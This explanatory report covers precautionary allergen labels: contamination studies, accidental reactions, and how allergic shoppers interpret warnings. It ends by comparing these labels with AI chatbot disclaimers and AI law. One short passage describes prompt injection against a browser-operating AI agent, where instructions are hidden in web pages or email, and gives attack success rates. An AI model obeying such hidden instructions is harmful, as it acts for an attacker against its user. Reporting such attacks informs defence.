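Unlabelled food is contaminated less often than labelled food, but it can still account for most of the contaminated products if few foods carry a warning. Versluis, Le and colleagues (2023), in *Accidental allergic reactions to food in adolescents and adults*, report that between 17 and 68 percent of manufactured foods carry a PAL. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 foods without a particular allergen as an ingredient, and the American rates apply to all of them. If 17 percent carry the warning, about 9 labelled foods and 16 unlabelled ones contain the allergen. If 68 percent carry it, about 36 labelled foods and 6 unlabelled ones do. The published range covers PALs for any allergen. Fewer foods carry a warning for one particular allergen, so the first case is more realistic for many shoppers.

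The risk also builds up because people who avoid labelled food eat unlabelled food every day. At 1.9 percent per product, someone who tries 50 different unlabelled products has about a 61 percent chance of eating a detectable amount of the allergen at least once, if the risks are independent.

Detectable amounts of allergen are often too small to cause a reaction, but many of those found in the British survey were large enough. Remington, Baumert and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Unintended allergens in precautionary labelled and unlabelled products pose significant risks* that most of the products that tested positive had enough allergen to cause a reaction in more than 1 percent of people allergic to it. This was true of products with and without a PAL. The edition of VITAL then in use would have called for a warning on the products with that much allergen.

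Zurzolo and colleagues point out that shoppers can't tell from a packet without a warning whether the maker assessed the product under VITAL and found the risk low, or never assessed it at all. A "free from" claim is better evidence that the allergen is absent. Manny and colleagues found peanut in one of 234 samples sold as peanut-free, and hazelnut in none of 56 sold as nut-free. The one positive sample was a cookie, and a person would have to eat 286 g of it to reach even VITAL's older, stricter dose of 0.2 mg.

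### Different batches and faint traces

In the Canadian study, Manny and colleagues tried to test up to five production lots of each product. Among products with more than one lot, they found peanut at least once in 20, but in every lot of only two. A laboratory that tested a single lot of any of the other 18 could easily have missed it.

In the chocolate bar with the most hazelnut, the three lots had about 9, 45 and 2,167 mg/kg of hazelnut protein. 40 g servings from the first two lots would contain 0.4 mg and 1.8 mg, both below the reference dose of 3 mg, while a serving from the third would contain nearly 30 times that dose. Someone with a hazelnut allergy could eat the bar twice without a reaction, decide that the warning was meaningless, and then have a serious reaction to a bar from the third lot. When contamination varies this much between lots, having eaten a product safely before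 is weak evidence that it is safe.

Even five lots may be too few. Nut fragments can spread unevenly within a lot, and the researchers tested only one sample from each. To test several samples per lot, they would have had to cover fewer foods.

The number of foods counted as clean also depends on the laboratory's threshold for a positive result. Manny and colleagues counted a sample as positive only if the test could measure the amount reliably, which for peanut meant at least 0.555 mg/kg of protein. Of the 628 samples with a peanut PAL, they counted 414 as negative even though the test detected a signal below that limit, and only 183 gave no detectable signal. This hardly matters for most allergic people, because a 40 g serving at that limit has 0.02 mg of peanut protein, about a hundredth of the reference dose. But the test can't support the claim that 95 percent of labelled samples had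 no peanut.

### Tracing reactions back to the packet

Shop surveys cannot show how often contaminated food makes anyone ill. In *Accidental allergic reactions in food allergy*, Michelsen-Huisman, van Os-Medendorp and colleagues (2018) followed 157 Dutch adults with doctor-confirmed food allergies for a year and asked them to report every unexpected reaction. Seventy-three people reported 153 reactions, of which 62 (41 percent) came from packaged food. Twelve of those 62 were severe, meaning they affected breathing or circulation.

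The researchers received 52 labels from packaged products or composite meals. The patient had read the label in 36 cases (69 percent). Those who had not read it mostly thought the food was safe, though three said the label was illegible and three had eaten the product before. In 19 of the 52 cases, the label did not mention the suspected allergen as an ingredient or in a warning, so reading it carefully would not have prevented the reaction.

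The remaining 33 labels presumably did name the suspected allergen. Only 16 of the 52 patients had not read the label, so at least 17 must have read one that named the allergen and eaten the food anyway. People who went on to have a reaction were also more likely to have said at the start of the study that they always read labels (58 percent, compared with 43 percent of the others). This may be because people with more allergies have more reason to read labels and more chances to react.

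A companion paper, *Accidental food allergy reactions* (Blom et al., 2018), reports laboratory tests of 51 products that patients had sent in. In 19 of them (37 percent), the tests detected between one and four allergens that the ingredient declaration did not list. The similarity to the 19 of 52 labels is a coincidence. The label count depends on which allergen the patient and researchers suspected and treats a PAL as a mention, while the laboratory count compares the allergens detected with the declared ingredients only.

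The amounts were large enough to explain the reactions. In every case where Blom and colleagues found an undeclared allergen, the patient had eaten more than the reference dose of at least one, or had eaten one that had no reference dose yet. The precautionary allergen labels (PALs) were a poor guide to what the products contained. Michail (2018) reports in *'A serious health concern'* that none of the six products with undeclared peanut carried a PAL, and that the products that did warn of peanut, egg or soy contained none of those allergens.

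The 37 percent figure, which the review by Versluis and colleagues repeats, is easy to misread because it covers only foods that had already made someone ill. Ford and colleagues tested foods from the shelf and found an allergen in 1.9 percent of those without a warning. The Dutch patients came from a specialist centre, most had several allergies, and 73 percent had a history of severe reactions, so they probably reacted more often than allergic people in general. Their reports predate the Dutch threshold policy.

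Reports of severe reactions in Australia and New Zealand also include many foods without a relevant warning. Zurzolo and colleagues asked allergy specialists and other clinicians about patients who had anaphylaxis after eating packaged food that did not list the suspected allergen as an ingredient. They collected 14 cases over nine months in 2016, and in 12 the clinician knew what the label said. Six foods had no warning, two had a warning for a different allergen, and four had one for the suspected allergen. The researchers concluded that these reactions did not seem to depend on whether the food had a warning. But people who avoid food with a warning have fewer chances to react to it, so equal numbers of reactions could still mean such food is more dangerous per serving. The team had no samples to test, and only 36 percent of the clinicians replied.

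### Children who ate the labelled foods

Some allergists think that patients who tolerate small amounts of an allergen could safely eat foods with a PAL. *Real-life evaluation of tolerance to foods with precautionary allergen labeling in children* (Graham, Benhamou and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier Geneva survey of the families of 100 allergic children who regularly ate such foods, most of them at least twice a week. Eighteen children had reacted, all mildly, and none had needed adrenaline or a visit to an emergency department. This is reassuring about children who already eat these foods, but a child who had reacted badly would probably have stopped eating them and so been excluded from the survey.

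Graham, Frossard and colleagues (2026) then tried introducing the foods under supervision. In *Risk‐stratified introduction of precautionary allergen‐labeled foods in children*, they first sorted patients by risk at hospitals in Geneva and Montreal. Doctors gave children with peanut or tree nut allergies a single 30 mg dose of protein from the nut in question, 15 times the reference dose for peanut and 10 times that for hazelnut. Children who had a moderate or severe reaction could not continue. Those who had a mild reaction counted as low-risk and went on to eat normal servings of labelled cookies, chocolate and breakfast cereal, with an hour of observation after each.

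Three of the 13 children had an itchy mouth after the chocolate, and none had a worse reaction. All 13 then ate labelled foods at home for three months, most of them three to five times a week. One girl reported an itchy mouth and throat after a chocolate-coated marshmallow, which passed without treatment. Parents' scores on a quality-of-life questionnaire improved from 2.86 to 2.31 (lower scores mean less burden), and teenagers were less frustrated by precautionary allergen labels. The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the new diet and how much from extra medical attention.

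Laboratory tests showed that some of the children had eaten the allergen. Three of the four chocolate batches contained hazelnut, at 23.5 to 126.2 mg/kg. Two of the children who reacted had eaten a chocolate with 3.36 mg of hazelnut protein in a 30 g serving, slightly more than the reference dose, so its warning was justified even by the new standard. The third child who reacted had eaten chocolate in which the laboratory detected no hazelnut. Three children with peanut allergies ate cookies with 0.36 mg of peanut protein per serving and did not react. The laboratory found no peanut in either of the two cereal batches it tested for it.

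The researchers had planned to recruit 35 children, and they call their results exploratory. Even if none of 13 children has a severe reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about one in five, at 95 percent confidence. The study excluded patients who react more strongly to 30 mg, so it provides no evidence about them. Makers in other countries may also control cross-contact less well than those in Switzerland and Canada. Even for the low-risk group, the screening dose taken in hospital was well below the most that a labelled food can contain. A 40 g serving of the most contaminated Canadian chocolate bar had nearly three times as much nut protein as that dose.

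## Surveys and accompanied shopping on whether allergic people heed the warning

Few allergic shoppers have seen the laboratory tests, so they have to decide for themselves which warnings to take seriously. Researchers have studied these decisions mostly by asking shoppers about them, and occasionally by going shopping with them.

The American team that tested 200 foods for peanut also surveyed people at patient conferences, 625 of them in 2003 and 645 in 2006. The share who said they would never buy a food with a PAL fell from 85 percent in 2003 to 75 percent in 2006. It fell for all eight wordings in the questionnaire, according to the International Social Science Liaison Group's *Consumers and allergen labelling* (2020), a literature review that the food agencies of Britain and of Australia and New Zealand wrote together.

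A ten-point fall is too large to be chance in samples of this size, but it doesn't prove that anyone became less careful. The team surveyed whoever came to the conferences each time rather than following the same people. Suppose that 90 percent of long-standing members of a patient group avoid labelled food, and 60 percent of newcomers do. If long-standing members made up five-sixths of the audience in 2003 and half of it in 2006, the total would drop from 85 to 75 percent without anyone changing their habits. That would be a big change of audience in three years, so some real decline is plausible. Surveys in Australia and New Zealand in 2004 and 2008–09 also found that a smaller share of people always avoided labelled food in the later survey. But the second sample was about twice as large as the first, so it too consisted largely of different people.

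### Members of patient groups are more careful

People who travel to a conference about food allergy probably take labels more seriously than most. The survey by Graham and colleagues gives an idea of the difference. In December 2021 they questioned 1,080 Canadians who had a food allergy or were raising a child with one, and who reported a diagnosis from a medical professional. Of these, 826 came from the database of the charity Food Allergy Canada and 254 from a panel meant to represent the general population.

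Overall, 54 percent said they bought foods with a PAL at least some of the time. The figure was 43 percent for people in the charity's database and 80 percent for the panel. Even after weighting, people from the database made up 72 percent of the sample, so the overall figure mostly reflects their answers. If the two groups had counted equally, the overall figure would have been about 62 percent.

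The panel's allergies may have been milder. Of its members, 58 percent had a prescription for an adrenaline injector, compared with 91 percent of the charity's contacts, and people without a prescription were much more likely to buy labelled food (79 percent, against 48 percent of those with one). But milder allergies do not seem to explain the whole gap, because the charity's contacts still had 0.28 times the panel's odds of buying labelled food after the researchers adjusted for prescriptions, age, income and several other characteristics.

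A British survey also found that most people outside patient groups do not avoid every labelled food. *Characteristics and purchasing behaviours of food-allergic consumers* (Cochrane, Gowland and colleagues, 2013) surveyed 949 online panel members who had a food allergy or bought food for someone who did. Only 34 percent always avoided products with a relevant "may contain" label. Another 27 percent bought them if the allergen was not among the ingredients, which defeats the purpose of the label, and 8 percent bought them regularly.

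The British figure may make allergic people look more careless than they are. Only 45 percent of respondents reported a formal diagnosis, so some may not have had an allergy. Adults most often blamed fruit and vegetables, most of which are not among the EU's 14 listed allergens and so seldom appear in a PAL. Three of the four researchers worked for Unilever, a large food manufacturer.

An earlier Canadian survey in the literature review found a smaller gap between patient groups and other allergic households. In a random sample of the population, 80 percent of allergic households said they never bought food labelled "not suitable for" people with the allergy, compared with 97 percent of those from patient organisations. That wording is unusually blunt, and the random sample included only 127 allergic households. Still, the result suggests that people who buy some labelled foods will refuse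 others.

In several surveys, people who had experienced a severe reaction were more cautious about labelled food, but a British survey of parents found no such difference.

People also have to read a label before they can heed it. In the British survey, 34 percent read labels every time they bought a product and 64 percent when it was new to them. Someone who checks only new products would miss a PAL that the maker added later. Of the survey's 49 allergic respondents who reported anaphylactic shock, only 23 always read labels. In Canada, 68 percent of the charity's contacts always read the ingredients, but only 32 percent of the panel did. A more recent American survey by the International Food Information Council, IFIC (2025), asked about allergen information in general. Among people who were aware of it and had a food allergy in their home, 61 percent said they used it often or always.

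### A softer wording, a weaker response

Shoppers take some wordings more seriously than others. Patient organisations surveyed 6,684 people, most of them caring for an allergic child, for *Food Allergen Labeling and Purchasing Habits in the United States and Canada* (Marchisotto, Harada and colleagues, 2017). Eleven percent bought food labelled "may contain", while 40 percent bought food labelled "manufactured in a facility that also processes" the allergen. The table restates these results as the percentage who did not buy and compares them with three surveys from the literature review.

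| Survey | "May contain" or "may be present" | "May contain traces" | Shared equipment | Shared factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US patient conferences | 86 | – | 79 | 64 |
| Marchisotto and colleagues | 89 | – | – | 60 |
| British parents of children with nut allergies | over 80 | about 60 | – | 40 |
| Australia and New Zealand, 2008–09 | 60 | 42 | 47 | 33 |

The share of people deterred varies between surveys because the samples and questions differ, but a statement about the factory always deters fewer people than "may contain", and even gentler wording deters fewer still. In *Understanding precautionary allergen labeling (PAL) preferences among food allergy stakeholders*, Gupta, Kanaley and colleagues (2021) surveyed 3,008 people in the United States. Of these, 85.5 percent said they never bought food labelled "may contain traces", but only 35 percent said they never bought food whose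 label mentioned "good manufacturing practices used to segregate ingredients" in a shared facility.

No American rule sets out when a maker may use either statement, so the second packet is not necessarily safer than the first, although it is sensible to be reassured by a maker that describes its precautions. A maker that wants to keep its allergic customers therefore has a reason to prefer the gentler wording. The confectionery industry also had an interest in the answers. *The Food Allergy Consumer Journey*, a report by FARE, an American patient organisation that collaborated on the survey, states that the National Confectioners Association paid for part of the survey.

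Many shoppers seem to believe that the wordings form an official scale. Marchisotto and colleagues found that 37 percent thought a PAL depended on the amount of allergen present, and 46 percent were unsure whether the law required PALs or wrongly believed it did. In the survey by Gupta and colleagues, only 24 percent of respondents answered all four questions about PAL policy correctly. The laboratory tests found that the wording was generally no guide to contamination, so shoppers have little reason to treat "made in the same factory" as a weaker warning.

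### From words to an estimate of risk

Surveys about wording ask people to imagine a packet or remember one. *Poor understanding of allergen labelling by allergic and non-allergic consumers* (Holleman, van Os-Medendorp and colleagues, 2021) describes two online experiments in the Netherlands in which people judged pictures of 18 foods. The researchers invented the brands so that nobody could rely on past experience.

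In the first experiment, 102 people each rated how risky 18 foods would be for someone with an allergy. Six foods listed peanut as an ingredient, six were labelled "may contain peanut" and six did not mention peanut. Participants generally judged the foods listing peanut risky and those not mentioning it safe, with the "may contain" foods in between, so the label did raise perceived risk.

The "may contain" label raised perceived risk less for people with allergies. Participants without a food allergy judged the labelled foods risky 82 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for those with an allergy or intolerance. The researchers suggest that allergic people take the label lightly because they have often eaten such foods without a reaction. Part of the gap could also arise because only 59 percent of the allergic participants were allergic to peanut, and the others may have thought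 about the label differently.

The second experiment compared three wordings among 99 other people. They judged "produced in a factory which also processes peanut" less risky than either "may contain peanut" or "may contain traces of peanut". Participants also took a health literacy test that asked them to interpret a food label. Those who scored higher saw less risk in "may contain traces of peanut" than in "may contain peanut", while lower scorers rated the two almost the same. The higher scorers thus noticed the difference in wording and were misled by it.

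Individuals also differed widely in how they interpreted the same words. The researchers estimated how likely each allergic participant with higher health literacy was to judge a "may contain peanut" food risky. Even without the most extreme 5 percent of people, the estimates ranged from 2 to 99 percent, so no average describes what "may contain" means to an allergic shopper.

In an older American experiment, summarised in the literature review, 4,049 people saw mock packages. Those who saw one of two "may contain" statements thought the food more likely to contain peanut than those who saw a statement about how the maker produced it. Yet people rated the production statements as more helpful and more believable. A regulator that asks shoppers which warning they find most helpful could therefore choose one that fewer of them heed. The Dutch participants, however, preferred "may contain peanut"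 to both alternatives, and Holleman and colleagues recommend using that wording alone, much as Canadian health officials do.

### What shoppers say in front of the shelf

For *Using 'may contain' labelling to inform food choice* (2011), Barnett, Muncer and colleagues accompanied 32 British people aged 16 to 70 with peanut or tree nut allergies on their normal food shop and recorded them thinking aloud. The researchers then interviewed each person at home and asked whether they would eat each of 13 packaged foods, six of which had a precautionary warning. Eighteen of the participants had previously had a severe reaction.

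Only three said they avoided everything with a "may contain" warning. Most of the others bought at least some labelled food and usually had a reason, often trust in a brand or a shop. One man picked up supermarket cookies labelled "may contain traces of nuts", hesitated, then decided that this supermarket would have warned him more strongly if the risk were real. Trust could also make a shopper take the warning more seriously. Another participant thought many companies put it on everything, so she became wary when a company she trusted to be selective used it.

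Past experience influenced shoppers just as much. A man chose a carrot and coriander soup with a nut warning because he had eaten it before without trouble. A woman with a history of severe reactions said of one product, "I'm going to keep getting it until I get a reaction". Past experience is a poor guide when contamination varies between lots, as it did in the Canadian chocolate bar, and the shopper finds out only by becoming ill. Another woman stopped eating foods labelled "may contain" after a supermarket chocolate bar with that warning gave her a reaction.

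Several participants thought companies printed the warning to protect themselves from blame, and one man compared it to the boy who cried wolf. Absurd warnings added to this distrust. A woman who had seen a nut warning on a bottle of lemonade reasoned that the one on a sandwich might mean just as little. If others think as she does, a needless warning on one food can weaken a justified warning on another, even when different companies make the two foods.

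Some reasons had little to do with the label. People took more risks when they were hungry or in a hurry, or when they especially liked the food. Others accepted the risk, knowing the warning could be true. One man compared the chance of stray nuts in a cauliflower cheese to that of a jumbo jet landing on his head.

The sample is too small to show how common each reason is, but the larger surveys give some idea. When Graham and colleagues asked people who bought labelled food what influenced them, 54 percent chose how likely they thought the allergen was to be present, and 52 percent chose having eaten the product before without reacting. Information from the manufacturer mattered to 43 percent and a lower price to 12 percent. In an American survey of 174 allergic people aged 13 to 21, 58 percent avoided food with a PAL, while 19 percent ate it because it had never made them ill.

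Distrust of makers was also common in the Canadian survey, but shoppers can believe that a particular warning is probably false and still want makers to print warnings. Thirty-four percent of respondents thought the allergen was absent or unlikely to be present and that makers used the label for legal protection. Yet 53 percent considered PALs very useful, and 45 percent thought a product without one could be unsafe.

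Watching people shop is better evidence than a questionnaire because it shows which packets they actually put in the basket. But a researcher was listening, the participants knew the study was about their allergy, and explaining a decision aloud may make people consider it more carefully than they normally would. All of this would tend to make them more cautious than usual, yet many still bought food with a "may contain" label.

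### Doctors who allow labelled food

Some of the people who buy labelled food are following medical advice. Health Canada tells allergic people to avoid all food that carries a PAL for their allergen, but Graham and colleagues found that 83 percent of the Canadian allergists they surveyed allowed some child patients to eat such food, and 69 percent allowed some adult patients to. Half of the allergists thought PALs were not useful in their current form.

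The allergists disagreed about who could safely eat these foods, so two patients with similar allergies could receive opposite advice about the same product. About two-thirds considered the dose at which the patient had reacted in a supervised food challenge, but only 19 percent used a specific cut-off. Three doctors in Quebec reported a cut-off of 100 mg, 50 times the reference dose for peanut. Most said the type of allergen made no difference. Those who said it mattered were much more willing to allow foods with warnings for egg, milk or soy than for peanut or tree nuts.

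Medical advice seems to influence what people buy. Gupta and colleagues found a strong association between what doctors had discussed with patients and whether the patients bought labelled food, and a third of the Canadian buyers mentioned professional advice as a factor. This does not prove that the advice changed anyone's behaviour, because people who already want to eat labelled food may be more likely to ask about it. But it complicates any count of people who "ignore" the label, since a parent who buys a labelled cookie after the child has passed a food challenge, for example, has weighed the warning against better information.

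### Reluctance to accept safe traces

Canadians who bought food with a precautionary allergen label (PAL) were not necessarily willing to eat their allergen. More than half of the respondents surveyed by Graham and colleagues sometimes bought such food, with an unknown amount of the allergen. But respondents were reluctant to buy a hypothetical food with an amount so small that it was highly unlikely to cause a reaction in the vast majority of allergic people.

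Many buyers of labelled food assume that the allergen isn't there, which they can't assume about food with a known trace, so this is less inconsistent than it looks. Graham and colleagues also point out that doctors have long taught patients to avoid their allergen strictly and warned that small amounts can cause severe reactions. Few respondents knew enough to question that advice. Fifty-nine percent had never heard the term "individual allergen threshold" or did not know what it meant, and almost half believed that food makers could reduce the risk to zero.

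Rules based on reference doses depend on people accepting such traces. Under the Codex guidelines, a packet without a PAL can contain some peanut, so a shopper who would refuse a known trace could eat one without realising. Canadians supported the general idea more than this consequence of it, with about 83 percent agreeing that PALs needed a standardised, scientific approach based on risk.

Australian families seemed more open to traces, at least when a health professional approved. In *Are food allergic consumers ready for informative precautionary allergen labelling?*, Zurzolo, Peters and colleagues (2017) asked families at a Melbourne hospital about a symbol for food with so little stray allergen that it was unlikely to cause a severe reaction. Among families whose child had had only mild or moderate reactions, about 56 percent said they would use such food, and 81 percent said they would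 if a health professional told them it was safe. Among those whose child had a history of anaphylaxis, the figures were 57 and 64 percent. The researchers caution that these are intentions, and that families might hesitate when faced with a real product.

### What heeding costs

Allen and colleagues cite a survey commissioned by Britain's Food Standards Agency in which allergic shoppers who avoided products with PALs spent 39 percent more time finding suitable food than people without allergies, and paid 11 percent more. Some of that extra time and expense would remain without PALs, because allergic people would still have to avoid the allergen as an ingredient and often buy a substitute.

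American figures show a similar burden. FARE reports that households with allergies or intolerances spend 5 percent more on groceries than the average household it surveyed. Of these shoppers, 55 percent spend at least a few minutes reading labels to decide whether a product is safe, and 64 percent buy the same foods every time to save time and be sure they are safe. Here too, PALs account for only part of the burden. The figures include people with intolerances and relatives who share their meals, and some of the extra spending reflects a taste for high-quality ingredients.

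How much a person's diet is restricted by heeding the warnings depends on what they like to eat. Barnett and colleagues cite a study of more than 500 biscuits and chocolates from ten European countries, in which 26 percent of the biscuits and 80 percent of the chocolate had a "may contain" label. Avoiding them all would leave a good choice of biscuits but very little chocolate. After leaving home, one young participant in the shopping study was too anxious to try new products and lived on chocolate muffins, fruit, vegetables and ready-made meals, including some that their parents had cooked.

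These drawbacks help explain why people heed only some of the warnings. If most labelled foods have no detectable allergen, a person who avoids them all accepts the drawbacks every week for protection that is only occasionally needed. But ignoring the labels can lead to reactions. In a Canadian study that Barnett and colleagues cite, 8 percent of people who had had an accidental reaction attributed it to ignoring a precautionary label. Each of those reactions was probably avoidable.

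### No trial in a real shop

None of this research measures how many purchases a PAL prevents. That would require comparing people who could buy a food with the label to similar people who could buy the same food without it. The International Social Science Liaison Group searched for studies of PALs published up to November 2019 and describes no randomised trial of this kind in real shops. Most of the studies it found relied on people's own accounts of their behaviour. The Dutch experiment included foods without a warning, but it measured how risky people thought the foods were and didn't require anyone to decide whether to buy them.

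The surveys are nonetheless consistent enough to show that allergic people neither ignore all PALs nor obey all of them. "May contain" puts off many more of them than a statement about the factory, which would be hard to explain if they ignored PALs altogether, and 80 percent of the Canadian panel admitted to buying labelled food. Most people seem to respond to some labels, and many decide packet by packet, based on the wording, the brand and what happened last time. The exact shares are much less certain. People who want to appear careful may exaggerate how often they avoid labelled food, and a question about buying it "at least some of the time" doesn't distinguish someone who makes one exception for a favourite biscuit from someone who never checks the label.

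A proper trial would be difficult to run ethically. Researchers could not remove a justified warning from food on sale without endangering allergic customers, and adding one to uncontaminated food would mislead them. Sales records might substitute for a trial when a maker changes its labels for other reasons. The Dutch policy of January 2026 creates such an opportunity by requiring makers to remove PALs they cannot justify. If allergic households start buying a biscuit soon after it loses its warning, while their purchases of similar biscuits with unchanged labels stay the same, the old label was probably keeping them away.

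## What AI warnings say and what they do in law

AI companies have no equivalent of a reference dose for deciding when a warning is justified. Most write their own notices and show them with every answer, much as food makers outside the Netherlands decide for themselves when to print "may contain". Lawmakers have mainly required companies to disclose that a chatbot is a machine. Courts have had to decide what legal effect a notice about errors has, and they disagree.

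### Where the warnings appear

The warning under the chat box reaches the most people. ChatGPT's has read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", and Anthropic and Google have used similar lines for Claude and Gemini. Like any general warning, these lines don't help the reader decide which answers to check.

OpenAI advises people to double-check ChatGPT's answers whatever the subject. In 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the company would keep giving this advice until the system was provably more reliable than a human expert "across all domains", according to The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source*. Under that policy, the advice stays even in fields where the chatbot already outperforms experts, because it is weaker in others. Under the Codex guidelines, by contrast, a maker assesses each food and leaves the label off if the risk is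 low enough.

| Warning | Who is likely to see it | Does it name a specific hazard? |
|---|---|---|
| Line under the chat box | Everyone who uses the chat | No, it covers any mistake |
| Caution inside an answer | The person who asked, while reading | Sometimes, for example that the model is not a doctor |
| Help page or guide | People who go looking for it | Yes, it lists kinds of error |
| Terms of use | Everyone accepts them, few read them | Partly, for example on professional advice |
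| Screen before an agent gets access | The person about to connect an account | Often, for example hidden instructions on a web page |
| System card | Researchers, journalists and regulators | Yes, often with test results |

Most of the specific warnings appear far from the chatbot's answer. OpenAI's guide for families explains which questions are more likely to produce false answers, but it is a separate PDF. The company's *Responsible and safe use* page advises people to "check citations, open links, and verify details". Someone asking about two medicines would have to leave the chat to find either warning.

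In its terms of use, OpenAI has told customers not to treat its chatbot's output as their only source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. The terms also limit what the company will pay if something goes wrong. They are therefore both a warning and a contract, but the contract does not bind a third party about whom the chatbot makes a false claim.

System cards, the safety reports developers publish about their models, give the most detailed warnings. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 explained that false answers could become more dangerous as the model became more truthful, because people who found it right on familiar subjects would trust it on unfamiliar ones. That is much more useful than "can make mistakes", but few of the people it concerns will have read it.

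Agents are an exception, because a company can show a specific warning just before the risk arises. When Anthropic began letting Claude operate a web browser in August 2025, it warned testers about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions for the AI in a web page or email. Such attacks succeeded in 23.6 percent of Anthropic's tests without its new safeguards and in 11.2 percent with them. The second figure is residual risk in the sense used for food, and Anthropic published it with the warning. Developers have since improved their defences, but a user who sees such a warning can still refuse to connect a bank account.

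### The decline of medical disclaimers

Cautions inside answers can also appear at the right moment, but in medicine they had almost disappeared by early 2025. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for online, 100 in each of five groups such as mental health and drug interactions. Between February and April 2025 they asked 17 models released since 2022 each question three times.

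The researchers counted a disclaimer only if the answer made clear that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice. They used software to search the answers for such phrases and also reviewed them by hand. The table gives the average for each release year.

| Release year | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
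| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

The fall is large, but the yearly averages make it look smoother than it was. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. In 2024 one model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, included a disclaimer in 57.2 percent of its answers. If the 2024 average weights all nine models equally, the other eight averaged about 1.3 percent. Most new models had largely stopped giving disclaimers by 2024. Google's did so a year later, when Gemini 2.0 Flash gave them in 2.1 percent of answers.

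The person asking about medicine would rarely have seen a disclaimer. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7 percent of its answers on mental health but in only 0.3 percent of those on medication safety and drug interactions. Across all the models, the rate for medication questions was 2.5 percent, the lowest of the five groups.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to consult a doctor as a disclaimer, because it does not reveal the model's own limits. But "ask your pharmacist before combining these" gives a reader better guidance than "I am an AI", so a fall in disclaimers need not mean an equal fall in useful cautions. The researchers also used the models through developer interfaces, which do not show the line under the chat box, so their results cover only the cautions that models wrote themselves.

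They also tested models on 1,500 medical images and reported that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The second number is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9 percent of mammograms, 68.8 percent of chest X-rays and 26 percent of skin images. The other three models from 2025 gave almost none, but the average across all four would still be about 10 percent.

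The older image disclaimers were better than a fixed line in one respect, because they appeared more often when the danger was greater. GPT-4 Turbo added one for 34 percent of all mammograms but 52 percent of those most suggestive of cancer. A patient who noticed this difference would have learned something about the scan, though few patients have other scans to compare.

Companies do not publish their reasons for dropping the disclaimers. In O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren't doctors*, the MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn suggests that dropping them may be a way to win trust and increase use. Companies may also have dropped them because the models improved. Sharma and colleagues found that models that read images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). But newer models were probably both more accurate and less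 cautious, so the correlation does not show that greater accuracy led to fewer disclaimers.

Sharma and colleagues want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is. Adapting it is the more promising part of this proposal, since a sentence that appears in every answer has the same weakness as the line under the chat box. Their tests ended in April 2025 and newer models have replaced the ones they used, so the 1 percent figure may not hold for today's chatbots.

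### Safeguards before warnings in the EU

The European Union's AI Act does not let providers of high-risk systems substitute a warning for a safer design. Under Article 9, a provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks of its system and reduce them through design as far as technically feasible. For risks it cannot eliminate, it must add controls where appropriate. It must also give information, and training where appropriate, to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The provider must then judge the remaining risk acceptable.

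Suppose a hiring tool ranks applicants unfairly low if they have taken time off to raise children. The provider should first try to correct the ranking. If some unfairness remains, the provider could have a person review every low-ranked application from this group. It should then tell employers about the remaining weakness. A provider that left the ranking unchanged and only added "results may be inaccurate" would not comply.

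Like the Act, the Codex guidelines put controls before labels. But the guidelines set a threshold for what remains after those controls, while the Act does not define "acceptable" risk numerically. Two careful providers could therefore disagree about whether the same error rate is acceptable.

Article 13 requires much more specific information than a chatbot's disclaimer gives. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could create risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. Article 14 adds that the people overseeing a system must be able to stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it. All of this is for the deployer, so a job applicant may learn only that an employer used AI, even if the employer was told that its hiring tool handles career breaks poorly.

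None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, days before the duties were due to start, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists systems for employment, education and access to essential services among the stand-alone ones. A general chatbot does not become high-risk merely because someone asks it about medicines.

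Such a chatbot does fall under the transparency duties in Article 50. Its provider must make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers must also mark synthetic text, sound and images in a form that machines can detect, and those who publish deepfakes must disclose that they are artificial. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that these duties began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking rule.

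Article 50 therefore requires origin labels, and a chatbot could comply fully without a word about the possibility of error.

### Timed reminders in California and New York

Two American states have gone further and require some chatbots to repeat their warnings. The laws cover companion chatbots, which can keep up something like a personal relationship with the user. Lawmakers were worried more about people, especially children, becoming attached to a chatbot or confiding suicidal thoughts to it than about factual errors.

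New York's law took effect in November 2025. The operator must tell users of all ages that they are not communicating with a human at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues. The operator need not repeat the opening notice more than once a day. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's SB 243 followed in January 2026. An operator must disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also, by default, remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

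The three-hour interval misses a lot of heavy use. A teenager who talks to a companion for two and a half hours every evening spends 75 hours a month with it and may never see the California reminder to take a break. The reminder is also meant to correct the belief that the companion is human, which the teenager may not hold. A person can know that a companion is a machine and still depend on it. Whether such reminders could harm lonely users is a separate dispute.

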